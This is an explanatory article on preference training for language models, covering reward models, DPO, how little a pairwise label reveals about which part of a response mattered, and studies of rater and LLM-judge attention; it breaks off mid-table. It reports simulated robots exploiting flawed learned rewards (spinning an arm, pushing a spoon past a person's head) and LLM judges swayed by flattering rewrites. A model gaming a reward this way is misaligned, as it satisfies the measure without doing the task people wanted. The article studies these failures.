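# Which part of a response a preference judgment is actually about

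## How one choice between two responses becomes a training signal

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers improve the model using judgments that one response is better than another. It suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as tact or a good plot. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places preference training between two other kinds of late-stage training: instruction tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

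A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a response can easily contain several hundred of them. A preference judgment applies to the whole response, so it doesn't show which parts led to the preference. Working out how much each part contributed to the judgment is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the first Moon landing, and the model produces two five-sentence answers. The first three sentences are identical. In the fourth, answer A correctly dates the landing to 20 July 1969, while answer B wrongly gives 20 July 1968. Both end with the names of the crew, A in a bullet list and B in an ordinary sentence. A rater, meaning the person or model that compares the answers, picks A. The rater may have chosen A for its correct date, or may have missed the date and liked the list. Either way, the label records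 that A won. If the date was the reason, the list is an incidental difference, one that accompanies the preference without being a reason for it.

### Collecting the pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Developers collect these pairs in several ways. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of its models, describes raters who wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses, which came from two variants of the model to make them more diverse. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

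A human rater can be replaced by a language model or by a rule of thumb, such as preferring the forum answer with more upvotes (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*). A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. Lambert writes that academic work finds synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, but that the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive asset.

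Careful preference datasets record more than which response an annotator chose. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons made by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For each one, three to five annotators compared responses from two different models on a six-point scale, from "much better" for the first response to "much better" for the second, and wrote a sentence or two explaining their rating.

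Much of this detail then disappears. The team kept the three scores that agreed best, averaged them, rounded the result, and left out ties when it trained its reward models. An even simpler approach, which Lambert describes as the most common, keeps only which response the rater preferred and discards how strong the preference was. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The standard training formulas have no place for raters' written reasons, and raters may not know their own reasons.

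### At most one bit

A label that records which of two responses was chosen carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both responses were equally likely to be chosen. If one response was 90% likely to be chosen, the label carries 0.47 bits on average.

A single choice between two responses carries at most one bit, while the responses in the HelpSteer3 data average 1,695 characters, or about 400 tokens of English. Identifying one token among 400 takes log₂ 400 bits, or nearly nine, so a single label could not identify the deciding part even in the easiest case, where exactly one token of one response decided the matter. Usually the deciding part is a phrase, or several things together, and the number of candidates is far larger. Reduced to bare choices, the whole dataset holds at most 40,476 bits of preference, about five kilobytes, for some 137 million characters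 of responses. Keeping the six-step scale would raise the maximum to 2.6 bits per judgment, but the extra information would be about how strongly the rater preferred one response and would not help locate the reason.

A label carries at most one bit, and it may carry much less. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the label a "one-bit message" and warns that a label can look maximally random while carrying almost no information about quality. To measure how much real choices carry, Xing used data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the right answer was known. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Comparing bars is very different from comparing essays, but the bars differed in only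 one respect, which everyone knew to look at, so a choice between two long texts seems unlikely to be more informative. It may be less informative, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from raters who had no underlying preference, and those labels carry no signal.

Wu, Hu and colleagues objected early on, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), that a judgment of a whole response "conveys limited information on long text outputs", since it does not indicate which parts contain which errors.

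### From choices to scores

To train on choices, developers need a formula that connects them to something a computer can adjust. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response to a given prompt has a single score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of each outcome:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

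When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to produce these scores. They typically take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The new layer reads that number off at the final token, after the network has processed the whole response. Training then minimises, over all pairs in the dataset,

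loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, and pushes harder when the margin is lower.

The loss doesn't determine how credit is split between the differences in the two Moon answers. A very simple reward model might score answers based only on two features, giving *a* points for the right date and *b* points for a bullet list. The margin of A over B is then a + b. The loss is 0.13 whether the model gives two points for the date and none for the list, none for the date and two for the list, or one for each. If training starts from a = b = 0 and uses only this pair, both values rise at the same rate, so the list ends up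 with half the credit regardless of what the rater had in mind. A real reward model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so it can fit the same choice in more ways.

Developers mainly use the trained reward model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the scores only approximate what people want and become unreliable when a model is optimized too far for them.

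In classical RLHF, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe in *From r to Q*, the reward model's score arrives only at the final token, but the algorithm has to adjust the policy token by token. It therefore trains a value function, which predicts at each position how much reward is still to come, and uses it to spread the score back along the response. The value function can show where the expected score rose, but it cannot correct a mistake in the score. If the reward model gives responses higher scores for using bullet lists, the value function will assign the extra reward to the bullets.

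The benchmark RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the verifiably better of two responses, on prompts that cover chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), measures whether a reward model detects small errors in content and how much style, namely length and Markdown formatting, affects its scores.

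One RM-Bench item, about Schrödinger's cat, pairs a correct answer with a copy that has one wrong word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model of the time scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong copy 4.47, and gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake. Wang and colleagues note that RewardBench has since become too easy, with the best models scoring above 95% by 2025. In its successor, RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), models mostly have to pick the one correct answer out of four, and they score about 20 points lower.

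### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on a known result about the reinforcement-learning problem above. Let π₀(A) be the probability that the model gave to response A before preference training, and π(A) its probability under the policy. The best possible policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty ties the policy to its starting point. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, lay out the next step, which is to solve this relation for the score r.

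r(A) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + β log Z

Z is the rescaling factor. It is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for the Moon pair:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)) )

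The policy now serves as its own reward model, and a response's score depends on how much training has raised its probability.

A language model, though, assigns no probability to a response in one go. It produces one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a response with tokens a₁ to aₙ,

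log π(A) = log π(a₁) + log π(a₂ | a₁) + … + log π(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

and the same holds for π₀. So the score of A in the DPO loss is a sum with one term per token, β times the log of that token's new probability over its old one. The margin adds up these terms for A and subtracts the corresponding terms for B. No term has a weight of its own. If training doubles the probability of "1969" in its place, the margin grows by β log 2. If it doubles the probability of a bullet mark, the margin grows by β log 2 as well. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, call this "uniform summation" and set it against how people judge, where one wrong token can flip a preference and filler words hardly ever do.

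In the Moon example, the first three sentences are identical and follow the same prompt, so their tokens add the same amount to A's total as to B's and cancel in the margin (though shared text can still distort training). The fourth sentence also cancels up to the year. The remaining terms come from the year, which is one or two tokens, and the closing list or sentence, which is perhaps twenty. The astronauts' names appear in both answers, but their terms need not cancel because they follow different text. The sum weights every token equally, and the list contributes many more terms to it than the year does.

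Tokens that count equally in the formula can still change by different amounts. If the model already gave "1969" a probability of 95%, that probability has almost no room to grow, so the margin has to come from making "1968" even less likely or from the list. The policy can also value tokens differently, since Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can represent any assignment of rewards to individual tokens, including one that puts all the reward on the year, up to differences that leave the best policy unchanged. But the loss for this pair depends only on the difference between two totals, so the policy can lower it just as well by learning to end on a bullet list as by learning the date of the Moon landing.

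## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the reason for a choice

A single choice between the two Moon answers doesn't show whether the date or the list was the reason for it. Developers train on many thousands of choices, but whether the rest of the data can settle the question depends on what statisticians call identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value, and unidentified if two different values would produce exactly the same data. A larger sample makes an estimate of an identified quantity more precise, but it can't help with an unidentified one.

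In the Bradley-Terry model, how often raters choose one response over another determines the difference between the two scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that this is possible because the sigmoid can be inverted. If raters choose A over B 88% of the time, A's score must be higher by log(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. Enough judgments of every possible pair would therefore determine the score of every response, except for an unknown constant added to all the scores for a given prompt.

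Comparisons can reveal the size of the gaps between responses' scores only because raters are inconsistent. A rater who always picked the better response would reveal only the order of the scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that choices with Bradley-Terry noise contain more information about the reward than error-free choices do.

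No developer has judgments of every possible pair of responses, so a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen. Those scores depend on which properties of the judged responses the model learned to reward.

### Only the differences within a pair count

Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as whether the date is right and how long the text is. The margin between two responses is then the sum of each weight times the difference in that feature. A feature with the same value in both responses adds nothing to the margin. Both Moon answers name the crew and have five sentences, so the choice between them contains no information about the weight of either feature.

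Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the error in the best-fitting weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But their measure of error depends on the data. If *e* is the error in the weights and *x* is the feature difference within a pair, the size of the error is the square root of the average of (e · x)² over all pairs. An error that changes no margin in the dataset therefore has size zero, and the guarantee does not limit it.

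Identifying k weights requires feature differences in k independent directions. More elaborate models of choice require more differences. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies raters with several objectives, whose choices also depend on how much those objectives conflict over a pair. Its identification result requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences, which is 55 for ten features. Even then, the comparisons reveal the combined value of a response but not the individual objectives.

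### The date against the list

Let c be 1 if an answer has the right date and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if it has a bullet list and 0 otherwise. The reward is

r = a·c + b·s

The original pair, with its margin of a + b, is a bundled pair, because the right date and the list are in the same answer. In a crossed pair, one answer has the right date and no list, and the other has the wrong date and a list. The margin in favour of the right date is then a − b.

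| Points for the date (a) | Points for the list (b) | Bundled pair: probability of choosing A | Crossed pair: probability of choosing the right date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |

All four sets of weights predict the same choice in the bundled pair, even the last set, in which a list counts against a response. Their predictions differ in the crossed pair.

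A thousand more bundled pairs would give a more precise estimate of a + b but no information about a − b, because weights with the same sum give any sequence of choices on those pairs the same probability. A single crossed pair does provide information about a − b. If the rater picks the right date, that choice is 7.4 times as probable under weights (2, 0) as under (0, 2).

Because bundled pairs move a and b equally, training on them leaves a − b at its starting value. Real reward models start from a pretrained language model, which already has tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two base models, Llama and Gemma, and trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs. The reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They ranked words for agency and for communion (roughly, getting ahead and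 getting along) differently, and the gap settled about a third of the way through training without closing. Larger preference datasets narrowed it, so some of the gap came from too little data rather than a lack of identification.

### Features that usually go together

In real text, two features rarely coincide every time. More often, some combinations are scarce, a case Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. For example, complete answers tend to be long, so few are also succinct. The weights are then identified, but estimating them takes a lot of data.

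Suppose two features vary equally, and their differences within pairs have a correlation of 0.9. By the error measure from Zhu and colleagues, learning the difference between their weights, a − b, as precisely as the sum, a + b, takes about 19 times as many pairs, since (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19. This number grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for each response's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the two features had correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They trained the reward models only on the texts and the resulting choices.

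On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. These pairs are harder, so accuracy was lower even at zero correlation, but the further drop came from the training data. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

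### When a robot learns the wrong reason

Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained on this game can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward. In their three main tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They recorded a skilled policy while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, so the behaviour ranged from expert to useless. In each pair of recordings, they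 labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, covering every pair among 324 recordings.

The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and checked it on 1,770 pairs from separate recordings. They then trained a new policy to maximise the reward model's scores. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate of policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate of policy trained on the true reward |
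|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning had worked as intended, since the learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. The true reward did not include speed, but speed and reward were weakly correlated in the recordings, and the reward model had learned this correlation.

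A small mistake of this kind does little harm on test pairs. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 0.05 points per unit of speed. Speeds in the recordings range from 0 to 2, so the mistake changes a score by at most 0.1. But a policy that learns to spin at a speed of 100 gets 5 extra points from the same mistake.

In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The misleading feature was the signed difference in their positions, which turns negative once the spoon is past the mouth. Because the spoon approached from the front in most recordings, this difference predicted the choices almost as well as the distance did. The robot learned to push the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

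Adding more comparisons helped some tasks much more than others. As the training set grew from 780 pairs to 52,326, success rose from 5.7% to 60.3% in the feeding task, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 pairs or more. Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons of the latest policy's behavior for 50 rounds. Test accuracy stayed high and the policies still performed poorly, even though the new comparisons should have exposed mistakes like the spinning arm.

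Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was one the reward model needed. Hiding relevant inputs was worse. When the reward model was not given the food's location, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information.

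These correlations were imperfect, but *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a perfect one. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. The test swapped the colours. When the reward model received each cube's size and colour as numbers, its accuracy in a picking task fell from 98% to 54%, close to guessing. When it received camera images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

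In both versions, the training comparisons did not separate size from colour, and the relative weights that the reward models gave these features differed between versions. The image experiment also used 500 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the form of the input may not be the only cause of the difference.

### When features interact

So far each feature has had a fixed worth. Suppose instead that a list improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one look worse. The reward then needs a third term, which applies only when an answer has both the right date and a list:

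r = a·c + b·s + d·c·s

The bundled pair now has a margin of a + b + d, and the crossed pair still has a − b. If both margins are 2, the weights (a, b, d) could be (2, 0, 0), which means the list has no effect. They could also be (1, −1, 2), which means a list lowers the score of a wrong answer by one point and raises the score of a right answer by one point. Another comparison is needed to distinguish these cases, such as the right date with a list against the right date without one. Choices would split evenly under the first set of weights, and 73% would favour the list under the second. With ten yes-or-no features and every possible interaction, there are 1,023 weights to identify instead of ten.

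Interactions also mean that something both responses share can affect which one is preferred. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level differs between summaries and stories. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the type of task cannot favour either one directly, but it changes how their difference in length affects the preference. A weight for length learned from summaries may therefore be wrong for stories.

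Hwang and colleagues had this problem when they combined two tasks. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so no single rule about colour could fit both. A reward model could still fit them by favouring red when picking and blue when placing. After the colour swap, the model trained on both tasks scored 60% on picking and 82% on placing, close to the 54% and 83% scored by models trained on a single task. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised its scores only from 57% to 69% on picking and from 67% to 77% on placing.

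Raters can add another interaction, because people differ both in what they want and in the prompts they write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one group that judged helpfulness and another that judged harmlessness. When each group had judged only its own type of prompt, all three reward models tested predicted its choices on the other type with slightly under 55% accuracy.

### Where in the response the credit belongs

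The same problem arises for position. If a response's score is the sum of rewards for its tokens, a comparison constrains only the two sums. Each Moon answer can be split into a shared opening that runs up to the year, the year itself, and the closing words about the crew. Here are three ways to assign rewards to these parts.

| Credit goes to | Answer A: opening, year, closing | Answer B: opening, year, closing |
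|---|---|---|
| The right year | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The list | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The opening, with a penalty for the wrong year | 2, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 0 |

In every row, A totals 2 and B totals 0, so all three predict that raters will choose A 88% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much freedom remains even if raters compare every possible pair of complete sequences without limit. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each unfinished text, and change each token's reward like this (leaving out the discounting of later rewards):

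new reward = old reward + Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token)

When the rewards are summed, each intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves only the value at the end, which is zero by definition, and the value at the prompt, which both responses share. Every comparison therefore stays the same. This operation, called potential shaping, turns any row of the table into any other.

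Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so the ambiguity harms training only because the dataset of comparisons is limited. A reward model that credits A's closing words will probably also credit bullet lists in other answers, including answers with wrong dates.

Comparing fragments of responses would help narrow down which part a preference is about, but raters of chatbot answers usually see only complete responses. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between fragments of every length, including a single step compared with an empty fragment, determine the reward of every possible step. Fragments of one fixed length may not be enough. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives small decision problems in which two reward functions produce identical preferences between segments of one or two steps but make different first actions optimal.

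### Equal and weighted sums

Adding up the token rewards also assumes that raters give every part of a response equal weight. Suppose the right year adds 1 point and each of the twenty tokens in a list adds 0.1. In the crossed pair, the response with the list then scores 2 and the one with the right year scores 1, so raters should choose the one with the right year only 27% of the time. If raters give the year five times the weight of any other token, that response scores 5 instead of 1, and they should choose it 95% of the time.

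Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the equal sum with a weighted one for simulated robot arms. They cite psychological evidence that people judge an experience by a few decisive moments. For each step of a recorded attempt, their method measures the distance d to the most similar step in an expert demonstration. The step's weight is e^(−d/τ), rescaled so that the weights in each segment add up to one. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. At τ = 0.7, which worked best, if one step in a two-step segment matches the demonstration exactly and the other is at a distance of 1.4, the matching step gets 88% of the weight.

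With 200 comparisons and one demonstration, the weighted sum raised the success rate from 2% to 41% on a box-closing task and from 23% to 75% on a sweeping task. On a lever-pulling task, where the standard method already succeeded 95% of the time, it added three percentage points. Access to a demonstration does not explain the whole gain, since other ways of combining the comparisons with the demonstration reached at most 12% on the box task. With 200 choices by human annotators, the method closed the box 56% of the time.

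Under the equal sum, the learned rewards were almost flat across a segment, although the true reward was concentrated in a few steps. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which they say stops pushing two segments' scores apart once the preferred one scores higher. The push only weakens, and at a margin of 2 it still has about a quarter of its strength when the scores are equal. A simpler explanation is that the comparisons constrain only a segment's total reward, and a flat reward and a peaked one can have the same total.

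The choices could not have determined the weights either. A rater who gives the year five times the usual weight and values it at 1 point makes the same choices as a rater who weights all tokens equally and values the year at 5 points. Using the demonstration to choose between these weightings meant assuming that the steps most like an expert's are the ones that matter to raters.

Xing proves a broader version of this result. In his model, a choice depends on the reward, on how much attention the rater pays, and on a default that applies regardless of quality, such as picking the answer with the list. If the defaults can vary from pair to pair, any set of rewards can reproduce any pattern of choices. Crossed pairs, a larger reward model, or more choices of the same kind can't rule this out. Progress requires outside information that restricts what attention and defaults can be in the model,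 such as evidence about what raters look at.

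## What raters respond to when they compare two texts

Psychologists were studying how people compare two options long before anyone trained a language model. Their participants were given two partly similar descriptions of cars, holidays or people and chose one, much as raters now choose between two chatbot answers.

### Shared features drop out

According to the cancellation-and-focus model of choice, a person compares two options by starting from one and checking its features against the other's. Features that both options share cancel out, and the remaining features of the starting option weigh most. When people see the options one after the other, they tend to start from the second.

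Suppose two flats are both cheap and central, but the first is noisy and the second is dark. The shared good features cancel out, the second flat's darkness weighs most, and people tend to pick the first. If the flats instead share their faults and each has a different good feature, people tend to pick the second. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) report both patterns in *Comparison and choice*, citing experiments by Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989).

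Houston and Sherman (1995), in *Cancellation and Focus*, tested cancellation, the idea that people comparing two options disregard the features they share. Participants chose between paired items, then evaluated both the item they had picked and the one they had turned down. Some pairs shared good features and had different bad ones, while others shared bad features and had different good ones. If cancellation occurs, people who have just compared two items with the same faults should disregard those faults and think better of both items. Participants did rate items from the pairs with shared bad features higher than items from the pairs with shared good features.

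In a second experiment, some participants saw the two items in sequence and others saw them side by side. Shared features cancelled equally strongly in both conditions. The extra weight on one option's features disappeared when people saw the items side by side, because they relied less on one item's features to decide what to look for in the other. Showing a rater both responses at once should remove this order effect, but the shared features will still cancel. Asking raters to list reasons first may also reduce the effect. Hodges found in *Reasons for the Referent* that it shrank when students listed reasons about two courses or candidates before rating them.

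The rater therefore ignores the three identical sentences in the Moon answers, and those sentences also cancel out in the training margin. This does no harm when the rater only has to choose between the two answers. It matters more when developers also ask the rater to score each response, because a rater who has just compared two answers with the same serious mistake may score both too generously.

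### Differences that line up

People don't give equal attention to everything left after cancellation. Medin and colleagues distinguish alignable differences, where both options have a value on the same dimension, from nonalignable ones, where one option has something with no counterpart in the other. The years 1969 and 1968 are an alignable difference. If only one Moon answer mentioned the flag, that would be nonalignable.

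Alignable differences are easier to compare and tend to count for more. In an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy that Medin and colleagues review, participants rated students who each had two scores, one on a dimension common to both students, such as English, and one on a dimension that only that student had, such as quantitative skill. Participants gave a dimension much more weight when both students had a score on it, and warning them against this did not reduce the effect. *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice* cites a similar proposal that a new product competes better by beating the established product on attributes they share than by adding a feature of its own.

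Alignment can even lead people to choose a plainly worse option. Tversky and Kahneman offered people two lotteries in which the colour of a marble decided the prize. One lottery was at least as good as the other for every colour, and everyone chose it. The experimenters then merged and relabelled some colours without changing the overall chance of any prize. The most visible difference was now that a green marble lost $10 in the better lottery and won $30 in the worse one, and 58% of people chose the worse one.

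If the same holds for text, a rater comparing two medical answers will readily notice that they give different doses, and may give less weight to a warning that appears in only one of them. How much a feature counts would then depend on the other response. A correct date would count for more when the other response gives a wrong date than when it gives none, whereas the reward r = a·c + b·s adds *a* points for it in every pair.

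In the extreme case, preferences are circular, so no set of scores can fit them. Tversky offered people five bets, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring bets differed by 25 cents and by 1/24 in probability. When people compared neighbouring bets, they ignored the small difference in probability and preferred the larger prize, but when they compared the two ends, they preferred the better odds. LLM judges can also have circular preferences. When Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had Llama 3 models compare responses from UltraFeedback, the preferences were circular in 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger.

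### Where raters look

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of what raters read when they compare chatbot responses. To build a dataset called PreferRead, the researchers blurred the text on the screen and let raters reveal it a little at a time with the mouse. They recorded how long the cursor stayed on each word, discarding stops shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than four seconds. The 300 raters each judged ten pairs, so three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The prompts and responses came from a 2022 dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and the responses averaged about 136 words, much shorter than today's.

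Raters reread something in 54% of the trials. They returned to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected response in 25.4%, and to the prompt in 26.1%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% visited their chosen response last. They may have been checking a decision they had already made, although a second look could also have made a response more appealing. Rereading was no more common when the two responses were similar in meaning.

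Raters seldom skipped words at the start of a response, but they skipped more as it went on. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response and 15.6 of the chosen one, even though the rejected responses were about 12 words shorter. Many raters seem to have decided partway through. A sentence that a rater never read can't have influenced the choice, yet the training loss treats its tokens like any others. Experiments with reward models trained on truncated responses examine the same problem in models rather than raters.

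Raters who disagreed skipped about as much as raters who agreed, dwelling on 57% of the words compared with 58%. Coverage would never reach 100%, because people pass quickly over words like "the". But agreement is a weak test of whether skipping matters, because three raters who all stop before a mistake in the last sentence will agree with one another and still miss it.

Overall agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. If two options are about equally popular, this means two raters pick the same one roughly 63% of the time. Raters who went back and forth between the responses or read more slowly disagreed more often, so some of the disagreement probably comes from comparisons that were hard to decide.

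The raters also focused on different words. De Langis and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of words both raters focused on by the number at least one of them focused on. This overlap averaged 0.16 for raters who agreed and 0.13 for raters who disagreed, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If two raters each focus on ten words, an overlap of 0.16 means they share about three. That may be no better than chance, since two people who each picked 28% of the words at random would have the same overlap.

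A rater may dwell on a word without liking it. One rater compared two suggestions for flavouring beef patties, spent a long time on an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, and chose the response that contained it. Reading data can show which words a rater probably took in, but not whether those words counted for or against the response.

The interface may have changed how people read. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than reading normally, as several participants in a pilot study complained, and the extra effort may have led people to stop early. Blurring also makes it harder to take in the layout at a glance, so the study could underestimate how much features like bullet lists influence raters.

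### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

Comparing two responses may draw raters' attention to whatever sets them apart, so raters might be less distracted when they score each response by itself. Tripathi and colleagues tested this on four open-weight LLM judges from 2024. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. They then asked the judge again. In one version of the test, the judge chose between the responses, and in the other it scored each response from 1 to 7.

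In a separate test, both responses followed the same three formatting instructions, which a program could check, but one response again had an irrelevant change of style. The judges had to assess only whether the instructions were followed, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Preferences flipped: choosing | Preferences flipped: scoring | Ties: choosing | Ties: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
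| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, the rewriting flipped about 35% of the choices and 9% of the preferences implied by scores. The larger judges were no more resistant to it than the smaller ones. When choosing, the judges hardly ever called a tie, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to ignore length. They usually picked a winner even when the texts had no relevant difference.

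These results alone don't show that scoring is better. Scores may be less sensitive to irrelevant differences only because they are too coarse to register small differences of any kind. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 6 would be unaffected by irrelevant differences, but its scores would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

Tripathi and colleagues have some evidence against this. They made worse responses by breaking one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, and had the two larger judges compare each with a response that followed all three. With both methods, the judges generally identified the better response, especially when the other had broken several instructions. When the team made the worse response more assertive, accuracy dropped sharply for choices, particularly if the response had broken only one or two instructions. Accuracy hardly changed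 for scores, which still reflected how well each response followed the instructions.

A broken formatting rule is a fairly large difference, though, and a scale of whole numbers could easily miss a smaller one, such as the single wrong word in the answer about Schrödinger's cat. The experiments also didn't test whether judges resist distraction better when they explain their reasoning first.

Scoring can introduce its own distortions when people are the raters. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a good chance of a small win and one with a poor chance of a large win, and overall people were roughly indifferent. When asked to name a selling price, they put a higher price on the bet with the large win, whichever bet they had chosen. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize. Switching from choices to scores may likewise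 change which parts of a response affect the judgment, without making it more accurate.

The best argument for scores is that choices leave out how much better one response is. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example with three questions and three ways of answering them. The model can't tell the questions apart, so it has to use the same approach for all of them. These values fit their example:

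| Approach | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
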